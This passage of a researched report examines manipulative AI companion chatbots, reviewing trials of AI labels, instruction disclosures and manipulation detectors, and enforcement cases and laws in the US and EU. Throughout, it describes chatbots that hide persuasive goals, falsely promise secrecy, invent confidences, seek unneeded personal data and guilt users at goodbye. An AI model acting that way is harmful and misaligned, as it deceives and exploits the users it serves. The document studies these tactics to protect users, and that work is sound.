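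Auditors also need company records to check why a chatbot behaves as it does. An auditor who can run the app with and without its persona instructions can measure their effect. An outsider can only compare Mira with another assistant, which may run on a different model, so any uplift would reflect the whole product and the persona might account for little of it. Checking promise accuracy also requires access to the operator's actual storage and sharing practices, since a privacy policy can be vague or out of date.

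But even complete company records can't show what would have happened with a different chatbot. To find that out, researchers need to randomly assign people to different versions and follow them for months. One group could use a companion that asks only what the conversation requires, and another the ordinary version. Every few weeks, participants could mark the disclosures they regretted and report whether they felt less lonely. If the companion that asked less comforted people just as well and left them with fewer regrets, the operator would find it hard to argue that the extra questions were there for users' benefit.

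## Trials of labels, warnings and detectors

Following users for months would probably require an operator's cooperation. Telling users what a chatbot is doing is easier, and researchers published three experiments on this between August and October 2026. People's knowing what the chatbot was trying to do made a large difference, but telling them that they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference.

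### Knowing it is an AI and knowing what it wants

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the last week of July, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice makes a chatbot less persuasive.

They asked 1,500 adults in the UK for their opinion on one of 60 policy issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a conversation of two to six turns with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra and gave their opinion again. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Only the notice differed between groups:

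| Notice | People | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions, including its position, its method and the order to hide its goal | 497 | 6.3 points |

The researchers could rule out an effect of the plain label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information. At least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

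A chatbot's purpose is much harder to guess, because an honest adviser and a paid promoter can write the same sentence. Daniel would learn nothing from a banner identifying Mira as software, but he would have a reason to stop if he learned from it that Mira's operator earns commission on loans and has instructed Mira to find out what he owes.

About half of the persuasive effect remained when people had read the chatbot's instructions. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, and the disclosure's effect may fade when people see such notices every day. On the other hand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr introduced the chatbot to all three groups as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so everyone had a hint about its purpose. Companion users usually get no such hint and might learn more from a disclosure.

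A disclosure also depends on the operator's honesty, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest operator can disclose only the purposes it has, so the disclosure would miss a false promise of secrecy that a model learned from its training text.

### A watchdog beside the chat

A separate program could monitor a chat for manipulation without the operator's help. *AI Watchdog* puts an animated dog beside the chat, and the dog barks when a language model detects one of five patterns. The patterns are flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming to have human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and making harmful suggestions.

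In the experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that had instructions to use a dark pattern at ten fixed points. At one point, for example, it favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

| Help | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
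| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings had a statistically significant effect. Of the people who got them, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no help. The researchers had expected the compulsory written answer to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in one-off decisions. But with only 30 people per group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance.

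Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the planned manipulations. The warnings didn't increase flagging or people's later estimates of how much manipulation there had been. They apparently changed people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulation, though people may have seen no point in flagging a message after a warning had appeared. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so it's unclear whether people given warnings also rejected good advice.

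The detector matched the planned script on 92% of turns when the researchers chose it from nine candidates, but on only about 80% during the experiment. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten planned patterns and gave about four alarms on the other 18 turns. Roughly a third of its alarms therefore came on turns with no planned pattern, although a few of these may have caught unplanned manipulation.

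That is tolerable in a conversation where more than a third of turns are manipulative by design. If only 2% of turns were manipulative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

A monitor must also read everything the user writes. The prototype sent conversations to the researchers' server, and they argue that a finished version should run on the user's device. Otherwise, people trying to limit what one company learns about them would have to share their conversations with a second.

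### Naming the tactic and the incentive

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed warning. After the chatbot's third reply, their DISARM interface shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. Tags below the replies then label the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can click a reply to highlight the manipulative phrase, see the name of the tactic and read about the hidden incentive it may serve.

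The researchers randomly assigned 488 Americans to ask a chatbot for advice with or without DISARM. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, adapted from the "Hidden Puppet Master" experiment. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

However, DISARM displayed the tactic and incentive that the chatbot had planned before writing each reply. It didn't have to detect anything, so the trial has no real false-alarm rate. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. The 78% shows what a warning might achieve if detection were nearly perfect, or if operators had to give monitors access to a chatbot's plans.

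Everyone in the trial talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the trial didn't measure how much people's opinion of an honest chatbot would suffer if a detector wrongly flagged it as manipulative. DISARM users rated the chatbot and its advice worse on all ten measures, including how capable the chatbot was, so a faulty detector could easily make people distrust good advice.

In early interviews, people found a permanent panel of evidence overwhelming and rarely used it, so Smith and colleagues designed the final version of DISARM to interrupt users only once and made the details optional. Users still showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. People who resisted more tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

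A warning system can also create what the researchers call a "protective honeypot", where people stay with a manipulative chatbot because they feel protected. Sometimes the best advice is to leave, but the trial couldn't measure whether DISARM encourages people to do so, because participants had to send at least seven messages.

### Two weeks of ordinary use

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in people's own conversations. They gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that used another model to check each reply for 14 kinds of problem, from invented facts to flattery. The extension recorded problems silently in the first week and displayed warnings in the second.

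It flagged 44% of replies in the second week. Users rated 647 of the warnings and found a third unhelpful. The share was higher for warnings about human-like claims (53 of 92) and private information (10 of 18), the two categories closest to Mira's behaviour. Users may find an accurate warning unhelpful because it points out something they already know or don't mind.

All but one of the participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed less. They asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of flagged replies, compared with 8.7% in the silent week, a difference that could be due to chance. Some also felt more comfortable trusting replies without a warning, which is risky when the detector misses harmful ones.

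### Removing details before sending

Other tools protect users without requiring them to judge whether a chatbot is manipulating them. *Redakto* (2026) presents software that finds and removes personal details before text reaches a chatbot. Names and addresses are much easier to detect than manipulation. *Guarding Your Conversations* (2025) cites a test on 100 clinical letters in which a model that can run locally detected 98% of the identifying information.

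The result also depends on what users agree to remove. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group submitted the transcript unchanged, another could edit it freely, and a third received AI suggestions for replacing personal details with placeholders or vaguer phrases. The suggestions led people to cut personal details by 41%. Free editing increased them by 2.6% because some people elaborated on their answers.

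The suggestions were least effective for the quarter of people who had revealed the most, who cut their personal details by 36%, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the least. People also edited their messages only after the interview, when a commercial operator would already have the originals.

Nezhad and colleagues tested a warning panel on ten students. The panel held back a message until the user had seen which sensitive details it contained. Nine students tried to send details that the panel flagged. Three disguised everything it flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. The students often kept details they thought the chatbot needed. Only one searched for sensitive information that the panel was not designed to detect, although several knew there might be some. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools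 into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said a privacy panel had made them think more about what they share, though this was self-reported.

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that removing particular words can give a false sense of safety because it ignores context. Daniel's message about his secret debt contains no names, but the account he sends it from may still identify him to Mira's operator. If he removed the debt from the message, he couldn't talk about it. Tools that remove words are therefore more useful to someone who wants help with an email than to someone who wants to confide.

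### Limits on emotional behaviour and memory

Operators could also change the chatbot itself. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that teenagers' companion chatbots express no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. In the farewell experiment with Jessie, people sent far fewer further messages after a neutral goodbye than after a manipulative one, which gives an idea of the effect such a change might have.

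An automatic supervisor could enforce such limits. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, using five models and 100 invented prompts. A second model checked each reply for problems such as guilt tactics and encouragement of emotional dependence, and added a warning where needed. With the supervisor, concerning replies without a warning fell from 12.9% to 5.2% of all replies. It caught 59% of the concerning replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable ones.

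The result is modest, and the setting was easy. The researchers tested single replies without real users, and one clinician judged which replies were concerning.

In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, disclosures rose faster when the chatbot had a memory, so switching memory off might reduce disclosure slightly. But few people are likely to turn it off on their own. None of the students in Nezhad and colleagues' study touched the memory setting until the panel pointed it out, and only two then turned memory off. Most of the others thought memory made the chatbot better or easier to use.

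Turning memory off by default would therefore probably protect many people who never open the settings, though neither study tested this. Users who want Mira to remember them would have to switch memory on. That seems acceptable, because an operator could offer the choice in one sentence the first time a user mentions something worth remembering.

### When the user is attached to the chatbot

The main objection to warnings is that they leave users to protect themselves. Daniel is tired and worried, and he didn't open Mira to check its replies for manipulation. Someone who loves a companion may also take a warning as an insult to a friend. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who attach emotional significance to chatbots they know are artificial. None of the trials tested warnings on people with a long-standing attachment to a companion, so the results may not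 apply to those who most need protection.

A warning can work without much effort from the user. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, dismissable warnings changed people's choices even though hardly anyone flagged a manipulative message. A disclosure can also put pressure on the operator. In the policy experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. If Mira's operator had to show Daniel an instruction to ask about his debts, it might delete the instruction instead.

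Smith and colleagues agree that users shouldn't be solely responsible for resisting. They suggest that when a user objects or refuses, the chatbot should drop its hidden goal or hand the conversation to another chatbot without that goal.

This reply works fairly well for hidden incentives, which an operator can disclose or remove. It is weaker for attachment, because a user may fully understand what Mira is doing and still not want to disappoint it. Preventing the companion from pleading protects such users better than warning them about it.

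### Whether anyone disclosed less

The three main experiments on labels and warnings measured opinions, choices and beliefs, not how much people revealed about themselves. Li and colleagues measured disclosure, but their chatbot conducted an openly described research interview, and participants removed details afterwards. Zhan and colleagues measured what people told chatbots designed to collect personal data, but varied the chatbots' instructions and models rather than warnings.

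A trial could tell half the users of a sympathetic, data-seeking chatbot what its operator wants. They might reveal less, or they might reveal as much but lie more, as people did with blunter chatbots. Some might relax because the operator had been frank with them. A drop in persuasion is not enough to predict which of these would happen.

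## Enforcement cases involving chatbots and manipulative design

Regulators can demand internal documents that outside researchers never see, so an enforcement case could reveal why a chatbot asks certain questions. But the documents regulators publish vary in how much they establish. An allegation is an unproven claim by a regulator or campaigner. A settlement usually ends a case without the company admitting anything or a court deciding what happened. A finding is a conclusion by an authority or court, though a higher court can still overturn it. The most detailed finding against the maker of an AI companion comes from Italy, and it concerns privacy notices and age checks, not manipulation.

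### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

In April 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, decided that Luka, the American company behind Replika, had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It fined Luka €5 million, according to *AI*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), covers Replika as it stood on 2 February 2023, the day the Garante ordered Luka to stop using the data of people in Italy.

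| Breach | GDPR articles | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| No clear legal basis | 5(1)(a) and 6 | The privacy policy gave general grounds for using data without linking them to particular uses, and gave no ground for developing the language model |
| Poor notice | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | The policy was in English only, gave no storage periods and could mislead people about transfers to the United States |
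| No age checks | 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) | Luka said Replika was for adults, but registration asked only for a name, email address and gender, and the app didn't block users who said they were children |

(A legal basis is one of six grounds, such as consent or a contract, on which the GDPR lets a company use personal data.)

None of these breaches is emotional manipulation. The Garante mentioned the "highly sensitive nature" of Replika's conversations and its unsuitable replies to children only to explain why the missing age checks were serious. Under Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation rule, it objected to Luka handling children's data at all, since the service was meant for adults. It did not object to Replika's questions. This part of the ruling did not cover an adult whom Replika had coaxed into describing a divorce.

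Luka could also comply without changing how Replika talks to adults. By February 2024 it had rewritten its privacy policy to give a legal basis for each use of data, and the Garante accepted that this breach had ended. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the rest of the policy and close the gaps in its new age checks. One gap let a child register with a false date of birth, then enter the real one and keep using the app.

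European law gives extra protection to information about matters such as health and sexual orientation. Luka told the Garante that users shared such information spontaneously, so the company didn't collect it, and that by sharing it users gave explicit consent. The Garante had listed the relevant rule, Article 9, among its concerns in February 2023, but it left the rule out of the formal charges a year later and so never ruled on Luka's argument.

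The defence that users volunteer this information is weak. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, people told a chatbot much more when it was instructed to seek personal data, so a disclosure that looks spontaneous to the operator may depend on what the chatbot has just said. Telling a companion about an illness is also different from agreeing to let a company store and use that information. But any authority that wants to punish elicitation will probably have to answer this defence.

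### The appeal and the second inquiry

Luka answered questions in 2023 but didn't respond to the formal charges in 2024 or ask for a hearing, so the Garante decided the case without a defence from the company. According to the Garante's website, an appeal was still pending in May 2026. A court may now hear Luka's defence for the first time. The published decision leaves out the passages about the fine.

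The appeal could be decided on grounds unrelated to Replika's conduct. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) reports that a Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine on OpenAI in March 2026, almost entirely because of one procedural point about cross-border cases. Luka raised its own cross-border issue in 2023, when it said it had staff in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. The Garante rejected this because Luka hadn't given even the name or address of a Dutch company. Luka's position therefore looks weaker than OpenAI's unless it can produce better evidence.

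The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka develops and trains the model behind Replika. It said in a press release of 19 May 2025, *AI* (2025), that it had asked Luka about its risk assessments, the kinds of data it uses and any steps to anonymise the data. Luka had already told the authority that it refines the model with users' reactions, satisfaction ratings and short snippets of conversation, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. This inquiry could matter more to users than the fine, because it concerns what happens to their conversations. There was no public sign of an outcome by early December 2026.

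### The complaint and the inquiry in Washington

American campaigners have accused Luka of conduct much closer to a dark pattern. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a 67-page complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. According to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), the groups accused Luka of faking testimonials, using manipulative tactics to sell upgrades and designing Replika to take advantage of vulnerable users.

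Such a complaint is only a request for action. Anyone can send one, and the FTC doesn't have to reply. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened a case against Luka, so the campaigners' account remains untested.

In September 2025 the FTC began a broader inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions. Luka was not among them. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and use or share personal information from conversations.

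The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it carry out studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so receiving one is not an accusation. The study was mainly about the effect on children and teenagers. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, had pressed for it after reports that employees might have warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users.

The companies' answers could show whether an operator rewards its model for keeping people talking, but the public may wait a long time for them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that these studies usually end in a staff report, often after years. The FTC's study of social media and video companies took almost four years, and at that pace a report on companions would appear in 2029. No such report seems to have come out by early December 2026.

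### Texas and the promise of confidentiality

The official allegation that most resembles Mira's promise of secrecy comes from Texas. In August 2025, Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that presented themselves as therapists or psychologists (JURIST, *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*, 2025). He said in the announcement that chatbots "assert confidentiality" while the terms of service show that companies log conversations and use them to target advertising and develop their algorithms.

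An investigator can check whether a chatbot's statements contradict the company's terms by comparing the two. Alleging a contradiction doesn't require a theory of manipulation or proof of what the user would otherwise have said.

Paxton's announcement, however, only opened an investigation into whether the companies had broken Texas law. He issued civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information. He was already investigating Character.AI and 14 other platforms under two state laws that require parental controls and consent for collecting children's data, according to Maginative's *Texas AG Investigates AI and Tech Platforms Over Child Privacy Concerns*. Neither investigation appears to have produced a public finding about what the chatbots promised.

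### Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company and its two founders in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot, although Utah had sued Snap in June 2025 partly over its chatbot, My AI.

In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the state alleges that the product induces users into "divulging their most private thoughts and emotions" and then manipulates them. It also alleges that the company collects chats, users' declared ages and session details for analysis, personalisation and profit.

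Kentucky's complaint offers less evidence of elicitation than its language suggests. Its examples mostly concern sexual content, self-harm and attachment, and they don't show a chatbot pressing someone for information. Some of the most disturbing are allegations repeated from bereaved families' lawsuits, which Kentucky has not established as fact. The state's evidence that the chatbots deceive people into thinking they are human includes App Store reviews, also taken from a family's lawsuit. Much of the company's own data and many of the chats are redacted in the public version, so outsiders can't judge whether they contain stronger evidence.

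The claims about data collection are more specific. Kentucky accuses the company of violating a state privacy law, in force for only eight days at the time, by unfairly collecting and exploiting children's data (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*). The state also alleges that the company didn't disclose that it was training its model on children's data (Law360, *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety*). A court could decide both claims from company records, without determining why any child confided in the chatbot.

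Kentucky is seeking at least $2,000 for each violation, LegalReader reports. Character.AI responded that it was reviewing the allegations and had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for under-18s in the United States. The company's bankruptcy wouldn't normally prevent the state from pursuing the case, but Kentucky would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy court.

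Other states have used softer measures. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies in December 2025 to urge stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general sought consumer protections in Character.AI's bankruptcy before the auction of its users' chats. They said that several states' investigations had identified "potential" privacy and consumer-protection violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). "Potential" means that the states hadn't yet proved any violations.

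### Precedents from outside chatbots

The FTC has punished similar conduct by apps and websites, mostly under a law against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof of intent, so a company can be liable for its chatbot's false promise even if nobody planned it.

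| Case | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp, online counselling | It told people that their answers to an intake questionnaire would stay private, then shared health information with advertising platforms such as Facebook | 2023 settlement: $7.8 million and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
| NGL, anonymous messaging | It sent users fake messages that seemed to come from real people, then charged for information about the sender | 2024 settlement: $5 million and a ban on offering anonymous messaging to under-18s |
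| Sendit, anonymous messaging | It sent similar fake messages and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | Lawsuit filed in September 2025 |
| Epic Games, maker of Fortnite | Confusing buttons led players to buy things by accident | 2022 settlement: $245 million for refunds |
| Amazon Prime | It enrolled people without clear consent and made cancelling difficult | 2025 settlement: $2.5 billion |

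The BetterHelp case is the best precedent for false promises of secrecy. The company asked new customers about subjects such as depression and suicidal thoughts, and reassured them about privacy while they were deciding how to answer. Mira makes Daniel the same promise at the same point. In both cases, the person can't check the promise, and it concerns something they would care about a great deal.

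But BetterHelp wrote its own promise, whereas a language model composes Mira's. Mira's operator could argue that it never made the promise and that its privacy policy contradicts it. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defense in 2024, when Air Canada claimed it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. That small-claims decision doesn't bind American courts, but its reasoning is sensible, because a company should be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers about the company.

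NGL and Sendit are closer to Mira's invented confidences. NGL's fake messages, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did", made users curious enough to pay. The FTC had objected to similar tactics long before today's chatbots. In 2014 JDI Dating, a British company, paid about $616,000 to settle allegations that it used computer-generated profiles to send flirtatious messages to new members, who had to pay to reply.

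In these cases, users thought a real person was interested in them. Daniel knows that Mira is software, so its operator could argue that no reasonable adult would believe Mira had lost its savings. An authority would need to show that the story misled him about something that mattered, or that it was unfair even though he knew it was fiction. The NGL case would be a much closer match if a companion claimed that a human employee had read his messages and was worried about him.

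The Epic and Amazon cases show that the FTC will treat the design of a choice as illegal even when the on-screen text is accurate. Epic's players could be charged for pressing a button while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Amazon's customers had to get through several pages to cancel Prime. Amazon's settlement also bars it from making people decline Prime by clicking "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That wording is a mild, commercial version of the "still leave cruelly" button on the companion app Cute AI.

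Both cases involved money, so the harm was easy to measure. The Amazon case also relied on an online subscription law that does not cover the disclosure of secrets. It is the only one of the five in which a judge is known to have partly ruled against the company. Shortly before the trial, the court held that Amazon had taken billing details before properly disclosing Prime's terms. To challenge a chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, the FTC would probably have to show unfairness. Under its 1980 policy statement, emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so it would be hard to show that a few minutes of guilt qualifies. The FTC would have an easier case against a company that pressured users into revealing sensitive information and then shared it, since it already treated the sharing of health data as a harm in BetterHelp's case.

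### The case against enforcement

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy aimed at hidden incentives in AI models. Under the draft, developers probably commit false advertising if they steer a model's answers towards aims that users don't expect without clearly disclosing it. The policy might cover a chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books, or one that recommends loans because its operator earns a commission.

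Keith Fentonmiller criticizes the draft in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). He calls it a solution without a problem because the FTC doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. He also thinks developers couldn't know how to comply. His example is Truthly, a chatbot that promises the truth. He argues that it might face charges for giving the religious answers its users came for, even though it openly declares its Catholic outlook.

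He objects mainly on free-speech grounds. The US Supreme Court has given video games full constitutional protection and has treated a platform's choices about what to show as editorial judgment. On this view, steering a model is a form of editing, and a government that can punish it could also punish a newspaper that promises accuracy while favouring one side. The title refers to 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on television adverts aimed at children for sugary food. The Washington Post mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress curbed its powers.

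Replika's history strengthens the charge of paternalism. Mills reports that users grieved over the change in their companions when the company restricted romantic features in February 2023 under regulatory pressure. The adults among them had chosen the relationship, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted protection from it.

These are good objections to a general ban on steering or emotional influence. Every developer shapes its model's answers, and few could tell in advance whether "You're leaving already?" would break such a rule. A ban could also require officials to decide how affectionate a companion may be, which adults can usually judge for themselves.

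They are much weaker against false statements of fact. Fentonmiller himself approves of the FTC's action against DoNotPay, which compared its "robot lawyer" to a human professional, and cites its order against Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of its AI detector. A chatbot's statement that "Nobody else will ever see it" is also a factual claim about a product. Officials can check it without judging opinions, and users lose nothing they wanted if the chatbot stops saying it. American free-speech law doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, although courts haven't settled whether a companion's reply counts as commercial speech.

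It is unclear whether a chatbot's output legally counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

Companies may also find it difficult to rely on both free speech and Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Kentucky argues that Section 230 doesn't apply because Character.AI's replies come from the company's own system. If the company sought constitutional protection by calling those replies its own editorial choices, it would strengthen Kentucky's argument.

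### Tactics that no authority has punished

No authority appears to have punished an operator for any of the four tactics that Mira used on Daniel. Each has a partial precedent:

| Mira's tactic | Closest case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| False promise of secrecy | BetterHelp's settlement and the Texas investigation | BetterHelp wrote its promise itself, and Texas announced an investigation, not a finding |
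| Invented confidence | NGL's settlement | NGL's users thought that real people had written to them |
| Request for data that the task doesn't need | Italy's fine on Luka | The data minimisation breach concerned children's data, not the chatbot's questions |
| Guilt appeal at goodbye | Amazon's settlement | It covers a paid subscription, not an attempt to end a conversation |

The enforcement gap is wider for tactics that involve no false statement. No authority seems to have imposed a penalty over a chatbot that flatters people into confiding, asks slightly more intimate questions each week, repeats a question after a refusal or waits until someone is upset before asking for personal details. The "one more thing" teaser, which kept people talking longer than any other tactic in the farewell experiment, has also gone unpunished.

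## Rules that could reach manipulative requests for data

Mira's tactics may be illegal despite the lack of penalties. General consumer, privacy and AI laws already cover some of them. American states have also passed rules for chatbots, mostly to protect minors, and the European Commission proposed similar rules in September 2026.

### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the FTC used against BetterHelp, bans deceptive and unfair practices. Mira's promise that nobody else will see Daniel's messages fits the deception test well, since it could mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. When a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand its claims. A story about lost savings that wouldn't fool an adult might therefore count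 as deceptive in a product aimed at 12-year-olds.

The unfairness test covers only substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid. Mira's operator would argue that an adult can avoid a guilt appeal by closing the app.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later violates that order. States also have their own consumer laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults.

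### When an agreement is not consent

Under California's privacy law, a user's agreement does not count as consent if a company obtains it through a dark pattern. The law defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Regulators may consider the company's intent but don't have to prove it. A company that learns its interface has this effect and doesn't fix it may still be liable.

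It is unclear whether a chatbot's sentence counts as part of a "user interface". It probably should, since people operate a chatbot through conversation. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which 42 attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns. The letter gives the opinion of prosecutors and is not a court ruling.

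The larger problem is that California requires consent in only a few situations, such as before a company sells the data of someone under 16. A company can generally collect personal data if it gives notice, and people can then opt out of having it sold. When Mira coaxes Daniel into disclosing his debt, there is usually no consent for the rule to invalidate. A separate provision limits collection and use to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the company's purpose. When that purpose is companionship, this limit has the same weakness as data minimisation in Europe.

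The GDPR is stricter because every use of personal data needs a legal basis. If that basis is consent, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a user who wrongly believes that nobody will read a message is not well informed. An operator can avoid this test by relying on another basis, such as its contract with the user, but it must still use data fairly and transparently, which rules out false promises of secrecy.

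Article 9 of the GDPR adds protection for "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may use such data only under a narrow exception, such as explicit consent. The woman who told Mira she was nine weeks pregnant disclosed health data, but Daniel's debt, though embarrassing, is not in a special category. The Garante's Replika decision did not settle whether volunteering special-category data counts as explicit consent.

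Data minimisation, in Article 5 of the GDPR, is the only general European rule that directly covers Mira's question about which bank issued the card. It applies because the answer wouldn't help Daniel sleep. A company could excuse many such questions by giving companionship as its purpose, but the GDPR also requires purposes to be specific, and a regulator could reject one so vague that it justifies any question.

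### European rules on manipulation

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, bars online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article has applied since February 2024, but two conditions greatly limit how far it applies to conversational dark patterns. A service counts as an online platform only if it spreads users' information to the public, which a private chat with Mira does not do. The article also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so it applies to few dealings between companies and consumers.

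That directive may be more useful than Article 25. It bans misleading practices and aggressive ones that use harassment, coercion or undue influence to get people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. In its guidance on the directive, the European Commission counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A regulator could therefore argue that a companion that pleads with a departing user exerts undue influence, but would have to show that the pleading significantly impaired the user's freedom to leave.

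Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans manipulation by AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A violation has several parts:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
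4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The article covers techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have planned the manipulation. An explanatory recital adds that the company need not have intended the harm. The significant-harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. Ten more minutes with Mira wouldn't meet it, but Daniel's disclosure might if it led him into a ruinous loan. A regulator would then have to connect the loan to what Mira said.

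Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Being two months behind on rent might qualify, though the Act's example is extreme poverty.

In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls the AI Act's safeguards "feeble". European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note that the EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions.

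### Twelve state laws on companions

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science counts 16 in *AI Chatbots* (2026) because it includes other kinds of chatbot law. California's SB 243 was the first companion chatbot law with special protections for minors.

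| | California's SB 243 | New York's 2025 law | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | Hawaii's already, the rest during 2027 |
| Coverage | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Chatbots that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters | Half are similar or broader in places, and five cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
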